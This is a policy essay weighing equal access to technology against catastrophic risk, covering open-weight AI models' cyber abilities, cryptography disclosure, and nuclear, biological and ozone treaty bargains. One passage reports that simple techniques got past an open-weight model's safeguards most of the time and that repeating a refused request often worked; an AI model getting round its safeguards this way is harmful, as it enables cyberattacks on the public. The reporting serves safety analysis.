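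In the last type, "surprising strangelets", a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who have agreed to use it accidentally destroy themselves. Wider access to information could help here, because outsiders might notice the mistake. Few people outside the programme could check the calculations for a secret American nuclear test in 1954. It yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because the scientists had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would not contribute.

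### How the danger grows with the number of holders

A simple calculation shows why the "easy nukes" type is so sensitive to access. The figures are purely illustrative, because nobody knows the real probabilities. Suppose that each person who holds a dangerous capability has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe with it in any given year, and that holders act independently. If p is that chance and N is the number of holders, the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe in a year is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one person does is therefore:

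1 − (1 − p)^N

Defences that stop 99 percent of attempts divide p by 100.

| Holders | Attempts that defences stop | Chance of catastrophe in one year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | None | 1% | 10% |
| 1 million | None | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 million | 99% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 million | 99% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

In this example, with a million holders and no defences, on average only one holder does damage in a year, but one is enough. Defences have to improve as fast as access spreads. Stopping 99 percent of attempts offsets a hundredfold increase in holders, and a further hundredfold increase would require stopping 99.99 percent.

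The same formula can compare two things technoprogressives want. Sharing wealth might lower p by making people less angry, while sharing a dangerous capability raises N. If a generous welfare state halved the chance that each of a million holders did harm, the annual risk would fall from 63 to 39 percent. That would be a large benefit, but offsetting a hundredfold increase in holders would require the chance per person to fall by 99 percent. The research on poverty, inequality and terrorism gives no reason to expect an effect nearly that large.

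Holders would not act independently, because people copy one another. Bostrom expects that one attack would make others more likely, since everyone would then have the idea. A war or an economic crisis could also affect many holders at once. Suppose that nobody does any harm in nine years out of ten, but that in the tenth each holder's chance of doing so is ten in a million. The average is still one in a million per year, but the chance that a million holders cause at least one catastrophe in a randomly chosen year falls from 63 to 10 percent. In the bad year, however, there are about ten attacks. Clustering therefore reduces the danger if a single attack is enough to end civilisation, and increases it if civilisation could survive one attack but not ten. If copying also raises the average, that rise increases the danger in both cases.

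Defences can also fail together. If a million people use a technology through the same safeguard, one flaw in it can leave all of them unrestrained. Suppose the safeguard stops 99 percent of attempts in 19 years out of 20, and none in the other year. The average annual risk is then about 4 percent, compared with 1 percent if the safeguard worked every year, and most of that risk comes from the year when it fails.

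Some holders are also much more dangerous than others. If 1 percent of them accounted for 90 percent of the danger, a licensing system that could identify and refuse those people would cut the annual risk for a million holders from 63 percent to just under 10 percent, while everyone else kept their access. Background checks are attractive for this reason, but Aum Shinrikyo's scientists had excellent degrees, and many might have passed.

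### Doubts about the hypothesis

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an early version of the argument, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier for small groups and warns that relying too heavily on governance has its own dangers. The nuclear record partly supports him, since the most destructive weapons ever built have stayed out of private hands for eight decades. But that is largely because the material is scarce, which would not protect anyone from a danger that consisted mainly of software or knowledge.

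The hypothesis is also hard to test. It gives no date, so a safe century would not refute it, and nobody can inspect technologies that have not been invented yet. Researchers can make more progress by studying particular technologies and estimating how much skill, money and material an attack would need.

The apocalyptic residual is also not a fixed share of humanity. Repressive policing might make more people want to destroy the system, so Bostrom's main remedies, ubiquitous surveillance and much stronger global governance, could be partly self-defeating. One invention can also counter another, as a vaccine can counter a virus. The image of the urn makes this easy to forget, though Bostrom allows for it and says that a period of vulnerability ends when affordable protection arrives.

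These objections weaken the case for drastic measures more than the case for caution about particular capabilities. A laboratory can decide against publishing instructions for making a virus more dangerous without having a theory about the future of technology.

### Money, supervised access and the means to build

How much danger sharing adds depends on what people share. The problems that Dennis and colleagues list suggest that sharing money is the least dangerous, followed by sharing access to AI systems and then the means to build them, though they do not rank the three themselves. The problems with sharing money are mainly legal and practical, such as companies' duties to their shareholders and the choice of recipients. The problems with sharing access include misuse and proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more holders. The problems with sharing the means to build AI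 include unsafe work by new developers and malicious development of harmful AI, such as AI used for cyberattacks or for help with biological weapons.

Giving out money carries a small proliferation risk because recipients can spend it on computing power. A household's basic income would not pay for training an advanced AI model, but a government that received billions could buy a great many chips. Giving governments money is therefore much safer than giving them powerful technology only while someone controls chip sales.

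Supervised access, in which the provider runs the model itself and monitors its users, carries more risk. Dennis and colleagues suggest that developers could offer their most advanced systems this way, at least at first, instead of releasing them openly. The number of users can then grow while the provider stops most attempts at misuse, but the provider of a very popular system must stop almost every attempt. With 100 million users and the illustrative figures above, stopping 99.99 percent of attempts would still leave a 1 percent risk each year.

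Supervised access can also work outside AI. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. A biologist in Nairobi could then have the same access as one in Boston, and neither could use the technology unobserved. This seems to be the most promising form of equal access for dangerous technologies. The drawback for technoprogressives is that the providers or their regulators decide who counts as a legitimate user.

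Sharing the means to build AI models carries the most risk, but the amount depends on what is shared. A cloud company can adjust or withdraw the computing power it rents out, and it could check whether customers are training a dangerous model. A country that has received physical chips is much harder to supervise, and Dennis and colleagues think chips with built-in controls need much more research. Nobody can take back knowledge of how to train a model. Computing power, data, skilled people and training methods are worth much more together than separately. Dennis and colleagues see this as an obstacle to sharing, but it is also a safeguard, because a malicious group that obtains only one of them can't do much with it.

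Dennis and colleagues accept that the added danger from misuse and competition could outweigh the benefits. The harm might also be greatest in low- and middle-income countries, which have fewer resources to respond. Reckless sharing could then fail by technoprogressives' own standard, since it would both increase the risks and distribute them unfairly. Some kinds of sharing largely avoid the problem. Governments and companies could pay for internet connections, or share what Dennis and colleagues call defensive applications, such as AI that detects new pandemics or protects computer networks.

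In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, an Oxford-led group (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) tries to combine fairness and safety in one plan with three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. They define benefit sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety", so a scheme that handed out dangerous capabilities would not qualify. They also set out what poorer countries need to have in place first.

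Technology transfer and non-proliferation conflict when the most useful system is also the most dangerous one. One way around this is to share systems that are useful but not the most powerful. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*, a companion piece by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), proposed public AI infrastructure built around efficient models and multilingual data, which countries could adapt for health, agriculture and education. A model that helps a rural clinic triage patients doesn't need to be able to design a virus. The paper also suggested open licences with safeguards, which might restrain a company but would not deter someone planning mass murder.

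### How long can developers hold a capability back?

The Initiative wanted governments to commit to open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Dennis and colleagues classify these models as a form of access. For safety purposes, they are closer to the means to build, because users can modify them and remove their safeguards, and the developer can never withdraw them.

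The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that the leading open-weight model on cybersecurity tests, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Barry's employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, calculated in May that the gap in general ability had averaged four months since January.

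*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July comparison by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap widened again between July and October.

AISI tested models on 70 separate security tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, did about as well on the separate tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier, but on the simulated attack it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results probably overstate what these models could do to a well-guarded company. One run of the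 simulated attack cost only about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with similar closed models.

Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but did not work on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. They published the analysis for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the comparison. But AISI, which sells no models, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests on open-weight models. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, repeating the request was usually enough.

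Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, its first model with this level of skill. From April 2026 it gave access to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues reported that anyone could download a model with similarly strong abilities.

The restriction gave defenders time to prepare, so its value depended on how they used that time. In the illustrative calculation, if a capability spreads from 10,000 people to a million after five months, the annual risk rises from 1 percent to 63 percent. If defenders use those months to learn how to stop 99 percent of attempts, the risk stays at 1 percent.

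Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had already argued in June that nobody could still confine these abilities to well-meaning users. That seems right, but a delay can still help. Defenders can find a lot of flaws in five months, although somebody then has to write each fix and users have to install it. The fix can also help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

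All these figures measure hacking or general ability, and AISI cautions against applying its results to other skills. Few cyberattacks could plausibly end civilisation. A gap of a few months would be much more alarming for abilities that could help someone start a pandemic, because developing a vaccine and giving it to billions of people takes far longer than updating a browser.

### The case for openness

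Openness can also make people safer. Outsiders who can study a model directly may find flaws that its developer missed or chose not to disclose, and some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires the weights. Open-weight models also make defensive tools available to more people. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' data elsewhere, and the developer can't later change the model or take it away. When a company chooses which defenders get access, it will probably choose well-known organisations, and a small bank in Ghana may have to wait. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders as well as attackers.

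Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers depends on how quickly each side can act on what it learns. One programmer can fix a flaw in software and send the fix to every user, so it often helps to have many people looking for flaws. A dangerous biological discovery has no comparable fix. Publishing it might speed up work on a treatment, but it would also inform potential attackers, who might need less time to use it than others need to develop the treatment.

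Openness also makes it harder for a few companies to monopolise AI. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists benefits such as more competition, access for developing regions, and more people having influence over how AI develops. Technoprogressives want all of these. These benefits also matter for safety because a monopolist could use a powerful technology to take permanent control.

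The calculation about many holders leaves this danger out. A company or government that controls a powerful technology may be much more likely to misuse it than an ordinary person, because it has more to gain and a better chance of success. Suppose only five organisations hold the technology, and each has a 1-in-500 chance each year of using it to seize permanent power. Their combined risk is 1 percent a year, the same as the risk from 10,000 ordinary holders in the first example. These numbers are also invented, but they show that having fewer holders is not automatically safer. It may be best to have enough independent holders to check one another, but few enough for regulators to supervise.

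The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes weighing the benefits of releasing a model openly against the marginal risk, which is the danger the release adds to what people can already do. This is sensible for a single decision, but it could go wrong over a long series of them. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than those already available, every release looks acceptable. After enough releases, the public could have a model that nobody would have agreed to release in one step.

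### The cryptography findings of 2026

Two AI companies faced a conflict between equal access and safety in 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, but they don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

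Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that OpenAI and Anthropic will not publish their methods. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies are restricting access to the research.

There is a good case for telling everyone about the flaws. People all over the world rely on this cryptography, and outsiders can't judge how serious the flaws are without seeing them. The companies themselves point out that people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive repeated attempts to break them, which normally means researchers publish successful attacks.

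But publishing now would give the method to criminals and foreign spies while most organisations still used the old systems. No single fix can repair a flaw in the mathematics, so each organisation has to replace the affected cryptography in its own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish this in the first half of 2027, and to replace it in critical systems earlier. If two rich technology companies need several months, many others will need much longer.

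Secrecy therefore looks safer for now, but it is very unequal. Two American companies and the US government know how to exploit flaws that affect people everywhere. The National Security Agency, which issued the public warning, intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it could have its own uses for unpublished flaws. Nothing in the companies' statement suggests that the agency has exploited these flaws, but people in other countries have no way to check.

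The secret may not last either. In Bostrom's story about easy nuclear weapons, the physicist Leo Szilard can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without explaining the danger, and explaining it spreads the idea. The companies had a similar problem, because they couldn't warn people about the flaws without also letting other researchers know that the flaws were worth looking for. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States also do AI research. If open-weight models stay only months behind closed ones, many more people may soon have a tool that can find the same flaws.

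The companies did share the warning and point to the remedy, and any organisation is free to adopt the post-quantum standards. But a public hospital in a poor country may run old software and employ nobody who can replace it. Technoprogressives could reasonably demand money and engineers to help such places switch, which would make them safer without revealing how the attack works.

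## Can shared benefits buy compliance with safety rules?

Many proposals for sharing technology are bargains. Under conditional benefit sharing, a state receives money, technology or access if it accepts limits on dangerous work and lets inspectors in, and it loses those benefits if the inspectors catch it cheating. This differs from unconditional help, such as a rich country paying for poor hospitals to replace their cryptography and asking for nothing in return. Governments have already tried versions of conditional benefit sharing for nuclear energy, biology and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

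### When does cheating pay?

Suppose a state has joined such an agreement and is thinking about breaking it in secret. Let G be its gain from cheating, p the chance that others detect it, B the value of the benefits it would then lose, and S any other penalty, such as trade sanctions. If the state complies, it keeps B. If it cheats, it can expect B + G − p(B + S). Complying is at least as good when:

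G ≤ p(B + S)

In this example, cheating brings a gain of 10, and being caught means losing benefits worth 8 and facing other penalties worth 4. Cheating is worthwhile if the chance of detection is 50 percent, because the expected loss is 6, but not if the chance is 90 percent, because the expected loss is then 10.8. The break-even chance is about 83 percent. The table varies the example but keeps the gain at 10.

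| Agreement | Chance of detection (p) | Benefits at stake (B) | Other penalties (S) | Expected loss | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak detection | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Strong detection | 0.9 | 8 | 4 | 10.8 | No |
| Sanctions only | 0.9 | 0 | 12 | 10.8 | No |
| Benefits only | 0.9 | 12 | 0 | 10.8 | No |
| Benefits that nobody can withdraw | 0.9 | 0 | 4 | 3.6 | Yes |
| Doubled benefits, poor detection | 0.3 | 16 | 4 | 6 | Yes |

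Benefits can replace sanctions but not detection. Replacing sanctions is useful because few states want to sign a treaty that offers them only punishments. Larger benefits partly make up for patchy inspection, but with a detection chance of 0.1, a state would have to stand to lose 100 before it gave up a gain of 10, and with no chance of detection, no sum is enough. Unconditional sharing doesn't deter cheating, because the state keeps the benefits whatever it does. It could still lower G, the gain from cheating, by making the state less hostile.

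The formula assumes that a state that cheats keeps its gain even after others find out. If they find out early enough to take the gain away, the condition becomes (1 − p)G ≤ p(B + S). In the example, complying is then better even at a detection chance of 0.5, because the state compares an expected gain of 5 with an expected loss of 6. So inspectors who notice a weapons programme in its first year are much more useful than inspectors who notice it after the first test.

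Sharing can also make cheating more rewarding. A country that has received reactors and trained physicists is closer to a bomb than before. If the shared technology adds g to the gain from cheating, the bargain improves compliance only when g is smaller than pB, the chance of detection times the benefits. With benefits of 8 and a detection chance of 0.5, g must be below 4. Much of the argument over nuclear sharing is about whether g or pB is larger.

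### The nuclear bargain

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful uses under an international agency. Through a program called Atoms for Peace, the United States began exporting research reactors and training foreign scientists, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, set out the exchange more fully. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 promise to negotiate disarmament.

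Each state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and IAEA inspectors check the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, and tries to detect a loss of that size before anyone could turn the material into a weapon.

Researchers disagree about whether sharing civilian nuclear technology spread nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. India, one of his cases, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test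 in a research reactor from Canada that used American heavy water.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, came close to the opposite conclusion. He found that between 1954 and 2000, countries with a working power reactor had a 0.17 percent chance of starting a weapons programme in any given year, against 0.25 percent for countries without one. If reactors under construction also count, the first group had the higher rate, at 0.51 percent against 0.20 percent. Chance could explain either difference. The percentages imply only about 15 new weapons programmes, one of them in a country with a working reactor, so a single extra case there would have doubled the 0.17 percent figure.

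Miller then ran nine statistical models, most of which adjusted for industrial capacity and wealth or for political conditions such as rivalries and alliances. None showed a reliable link between nuclear power and weapons programmes, and seven suggested that nuclear power reduced them. Among countries that sought the bomb after 1954, four of the nine with nuclear energy programmes got it, as did three of the eight without.

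The two findings are compatible, because Fuhrmann and Miller counted different things. Fuhrmann included every kind of civilian help, and more than 20 countries in his data signed an agreement about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller looked only at countries that were building or running one. A physics education adds to the gain from cheating, and nobody can take it back. A power station also needs a steady supply of fuel, so its owner has something to lose by cheating. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to export only under inspection.

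Taiwan shows how shared benefits can secure compliance. In the 1970s it had a nuclear weapons programme and was also building power stations that ran on American uranium. Most officials at a 1977 meeting argued that Taiwan had to accept American demands, because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat, and Canada warned that it would not supply reactors unless South Korea gave up a plant for extracting plutonium. Both countries ended their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. But the United States had also threatened to withdraw military protection and aid, so access to nuclear fuel and reactors was not the only reason.

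Miller found signs that energy programmes also make weapons programmes easier to detect. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking the bomb, analysts underestimated the weapons programme 15 percent of the time when the country had an energy programme and 52 percent of the time when it did not. But assessments of countries with energy programmes were not much more accurate overall, because 48 percent of them were overestimates, compared with 15 percent for the other countries. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since governments choose what to declassify.

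False alarms weaken the incentive to comply, because a state that might be punished anyway gains less by complying. If f is the chance that others wrongly punish an honest state, the condition for compliance tightens to G ≤ (p − f)(B + S). In the example with strong detection, a 10 percent chance of wrongful punishment lowers the right-hand side from 10.8 to 9.6, which makes cheating worthwhile again.

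Some states avoided the bargain by pursuing nuclear weapons in secret, without an energy programme. After Israel bombed Iraq's main reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium, largely undetected. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme there and thought Iraq would need a large foreign reactor to make a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the Gulf War of 1991 exposed the programme. In 1997 the IAEA's members agreed to stronger inspection powers, partly to help the agency find undeclared sites, though each state can choose whether to adopt them.

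Suppliers also undermined the bargain by ignoring its conditions. In his dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), Fuhrmann found that states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive civilian nuclear technology, while states that had legally renounced the weapons were less likely to. Suppliers mainly used their exports to strengthen allies and the enemies of their enemies. A benefit that goes more readily to cheats than to honest states is worse than an unconditional gift. (This also complicates the finding that help leads to weapons programmes, since some governments may have sought the help because they were already considering a bomb.)

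In 1978 the United States began to require inspection of all of a customer's nuclear facilities, not just those it had supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992. But the United States waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan because it had other priorities. In 2005 it agreed to sell reactor parts and fuel to India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa's leaders, by contrast, believed that sanctions against apartheid would continue even if they gave up their weapons programme, so those sanctions gave them no reason to end it.

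Suppliers have had limited success in keeping the most sensitive nuclear technology out of the bargain. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), President George W. Bush asked suppliers in 2004 to stop selling the means to enrich uranium or extract plutonium to states that lacked them, but the suppliers could not agree. The Obama administration then tried to add similar restrictions to some of its cooperation agreements. The United Arab Emirates accepted them in 2009, but several other countries have refused.

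North Korea shows the risk of delivering benefits late. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors that would be harder to use for weapons. Main construction of the reactors did not begin until 2002. That year the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and construction stopped in 2003. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. Inspectors had monitored the frozen reactor, but there was no agreed way to search for enrichment elsewhere. In *The Right Tool*, Petrovics (2021) judges that policies for reversing weapons programmes, whether by threats or rewards, have "at best imperfect records of success".

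Miller's explanation for his results supports conditional sharing more than sharing in general. He thinks governments feared that nuclear power would spread nuclear weapons, so they attached inspections and threats to it, which partly prevented that spread. Without those conditions, reactors might have spread nuclear weapons as governments feared.

### A biological treaty with half a bargain

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, sets out a bargain but provides little means of enforcing it. Its members give up biological weapons, and Article X gives them a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Its drafters created no inspectorate and no fund to pay for the exchange. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. The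 Soviet Union, one of the five, belonged to the convention but ran a vast secret biological weapons programme until the early 1990s. Outsiders learned its scale mainly from scientists who defected.

Between 1995 and 2001, the members negotiated a protocol to fill the gaps. It would have required laboratories to declare certain work and allowed international staff to visit them and investigate suspicions. Western governments mostly wanted these checks, while many developing countries wanted more technology. They objected to the Australia Group, an informal club of mostly rich states that coordinates limits on exports of dual-use chemicals and biological equipment. Iran and others argued that treaty members should not face extra restrictions. The exporters replied that they needed the restrictions to avoid helping anyone build a weapon.

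Each side had good reason to want the other to move first. Exporters had little way to tell honest customers from dishonest ones without inspections, and a developing country that opened its laboratories to foreigners would have gained very little unless trade increased. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the visits would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets and its own research on defences. The negotiations collapsed, ending the proposals for both inspections and technology transfer.

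The American complaint about detection was partly justified. A tank that grows cells for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a laboratory can sterilise the tank within hours. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing plutonium, but microbes multiply, so a scientist can take a few cells without noticeably changing the inventory. A better protocol might have raised the chance of detection from almost zero to a modest level. Under the formula, that would deter a state with little to gain, but probably not one that thought its survival depended on the weapons.

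The members tried again in December 2022, when they set up a working group to consider verification, international cooperation and several other subjects together. Two years later the group failed to agree on a package that included a mechanism to promote cooperation and another to review scientific developments. The convention's permanent support unit has about four staff, while the IAEA has around 2,500. Linking technology sharing to inspection makes sense in principle, but here it has also let a dispute over one delay the other.

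### Why the ozone bargain worked

The Montreal Protocol, agreed in 1987, is the best example of conditional sharing. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. These include chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Rich countries had caused most of the damage, while China and India expected to make many more refrigerators and saw no reason to pay to fix a problem they had barely contributed to.

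In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost developing countries face in replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. Donors set its first three-year budget at $160 million and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion.

The Protocol also barred members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the agreement, unless those countries could show that they were following the same rules. A country that stayed out would lose both the money and much of its market. The trade rules discouraged companies from moving CFC production to countries that had not joined, and the fund made it easier for poor countries to accept those rules. It is hard to say whether the fund or the trade rules mattered more, because both applied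 to nearly all developing countries. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, and countries have now phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals.

The members used both tools on Russia as well. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its exports and tied international funding to its progress. Donors later paid to close the factories, and production ended in 2000. A country that had simply run out of money could admit it and get help, which gave it less reason to hide the problem.

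Detection was unusually easy, because CFCs mix into the atmosphere and scientists can measure them from anywhere. Even so, atmospheric scientists did not report until 2018 that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had risen since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Other researchers used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China, where campaigners had already found factories using the chemical to make foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen most of the way back.

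The Protocol also required much less than an arms treaty does. Companies found affordable substitutes for most uses, and no government thought that giving up CFCs would leave it vulnerable to an enemy. The gain from cheating was small, so moderate benefits and penalties could outweigh it. Technoprogressives can fairly claim the ozone fund as a success for combining shared benefits with regulation, but it doesn't show that a similar fund could persuade a great power to give up a military advantage.

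### Offering AI benefits in return for restraint

Other writers besides Dennis and colleagues want a bargain of this kind over AI. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a proposal for American policy, calls it strategic benefit sharing, because the United States would do it for its own security as well as for fairness. It discusses Cullen O'Keefe's idea of a coalition of states that would regulate AI at home, prevent the spread of harmful capabilities, and share benefits to "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation".

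The benefits could include money, electricity grids, new medicines, military protection, or a say in how developers test their models. The United States could also provide AI through its own servers, offer a model one to three generations behind the best, or supply a system built only for one purpose, such as healthcare. Supervised access is better suited than a reactor to a deal that depends on compliance, because the supplier can withdraw it immediately and limit how much it increases what a country gains by cheating.

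*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests a second, more ambitious trade, in which a rival state stops its riskiest AI work and the United States gives it defensive AI systems in return. With its lead secure, the United States could then slow down and spend longer on safety. The trade would reduce racing only if the United States did slow down, which the rival would want to check.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose what they call a conditional treaty, covering any AI model whose training uses more than a set amount of computing power. National AI safety institutes would examine the models during development, and if they found that a project posed an unacceptable risk, the treaty's members would have to pause it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten think benefit sharing and trade are the most promising incentives to join.

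The trade incentive they describe closely resembles the one in the Montreal Protocol. An international body would certify that states enforced common safety standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. They also cite research by Hoffman and others that found treaties work better when they deal with trade or finance and include means of enforcement. Trade restrictions would give a country that cared little about AI aid a reason to join, but only if the biggest markets took part.

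### What would a rival accept?

A poor country might accept a great deal of regulation in exchange for better hospitals and cheap AI. A government that hopes to lead the world in AI has far more to gain from cheating. If it valued a secret lead at 100 instead of 10, and the chance of detection was 0.9, only the threat of losing something worth more than 111 would deter it. Few packages of medicines and model access are worth that much to a great power.

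*Sharing the AI Windfall* recognises the problem and distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing, which changes the balance of power between the two sides. For example, China might refuse to stop its most advanced work for money alone, but agree if it gained real control over what the American systems did. That could be a fair trade, and it would also make it harder for one state to dominate the others. But it would be very hard to persuade American politicians to accept it, because they would be giving up the advantage that made their offer valuable.

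A benefit is also a weak incentive to comply if the recipient can get it elsewhere. Dennis and colleagues note that AI may spread through ordinary markets without any deliberate sharing, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones. If free models could replace three quarters of the benefits in the worked example, the amount at stake would fall from 8 to 2, and the expected loss from cheating would fall from 10.8 to 5.4. Openness makes access much more equal, but it leaves less for a treaty to offer. Computing power would probably be a better incentive than models, because chips can't be downloaded.

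The recipient must also believe that the benefits will keep coming. If it sees only a 50% chance of receiving them, it has 4 at stake instead of 8, and the expected loss is only 7.2 even with strong detection. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests taking small, reversible steps and placing valuable assets in escrow, which a state would lose if it broke the agreement. For example, China might at first halt a project without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. Providing all the benefits in advance would remove the doubt about receiving them, but the supplier would then have nothing to withdraw if the recipient broke the rules.

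These methods may stop working if one state comes close to a decisive advantage, since it could then break almost any agreement with few consequences. Companies that pledge to share their winnings could likewise break their pledges if they gained such an advantage. Other states that expected this would want their share of control early, while their cooperation still mattered.

### The price of dependence

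In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) fear that sharing will reinforce the power of the United States and China. Other countries would have to choose one of them as a supplier, and would gain little ability to develop AI for themselves. They point out that earlier promises to share have often disappointed poorer countries. Some, for instance, provided genetic samples for research and then struggled to get the resulting pandemic products.

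Conditional sharing works only if the recipient depends to some degree on the supplier. Taiwan gave way because it could not easily replace American uranium. A country that could build its own advanced AI would have little to fear from losing access to someone else's, so the more a programme makes countries self-reliant, the less it can enforce safety rules. Technoprogressives who want both self-reliance and enforceable safety rules will have to accept less of one of them.

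They could still make the dependence fairer. The Multilateral Fund's executive committee has seven members from donor countries and seven from developing countries, and decisions put to a vote need a majority within each group. An AI fund with similar rules could decide on published grounds who had broken the agreement, so an American president could not cut off a country over an unrelated quarrel. Wiaterek and Snoeij also suggest that countries with large markets, such as India, could bargain for better terms, including the means to develop advanced systems locally.

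A more basic weakness is that the bargain mainly restrains the recipients, while the most dangerous AI projects may belong to the suppliers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same imbalance. States without nuclear weapons accept inspections and can lose their supply of nuclear fuel, but the five recognised nuclear powers face no comparable penalty if they fail to disarm. Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined. Since neither depends much on aid from other countries, each would need a reason to comply other than shared benefits, such as fear of an accident or the knowledge that the other had also stopped.

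### Could inspectors see enough?

In some ways a large AI project is easier to find than a secret enrichment plant. Miller cites research showing that most countries that developed gas centrifuges on their own did so undetected, because the machines fit in modest buildings and give off few signs. Training an advanced model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Scholefield and colleagues list ways to find the sites, including satellite and infrared images, power consumption, customs records, and reports from chip sellers and cloud companies. Inspectors could then visit at short notice, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

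But finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its computers are doing, because the same chips can train a dangerous model, run a harmless one or forecast the weather. Chips with built-in controls might eventually help, but governments might have to replace or modify chips already in use. A state could also split a project between several sites, or steal a finished model and avoid most of the training.

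Even inspectors with full access might not know whether a model was safe. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests can miss dangerous abilities and that small changes in wording can alter the results. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, but there is no comparable way to measure how dangerous a model is. A treaty that punished states for dangerous models would therefore lead to missed violations and false accusations. A treaty that punished states for hiding chips or refusing inspections would be easier to enforce, but a state could comply with it and still build a dangerous model.

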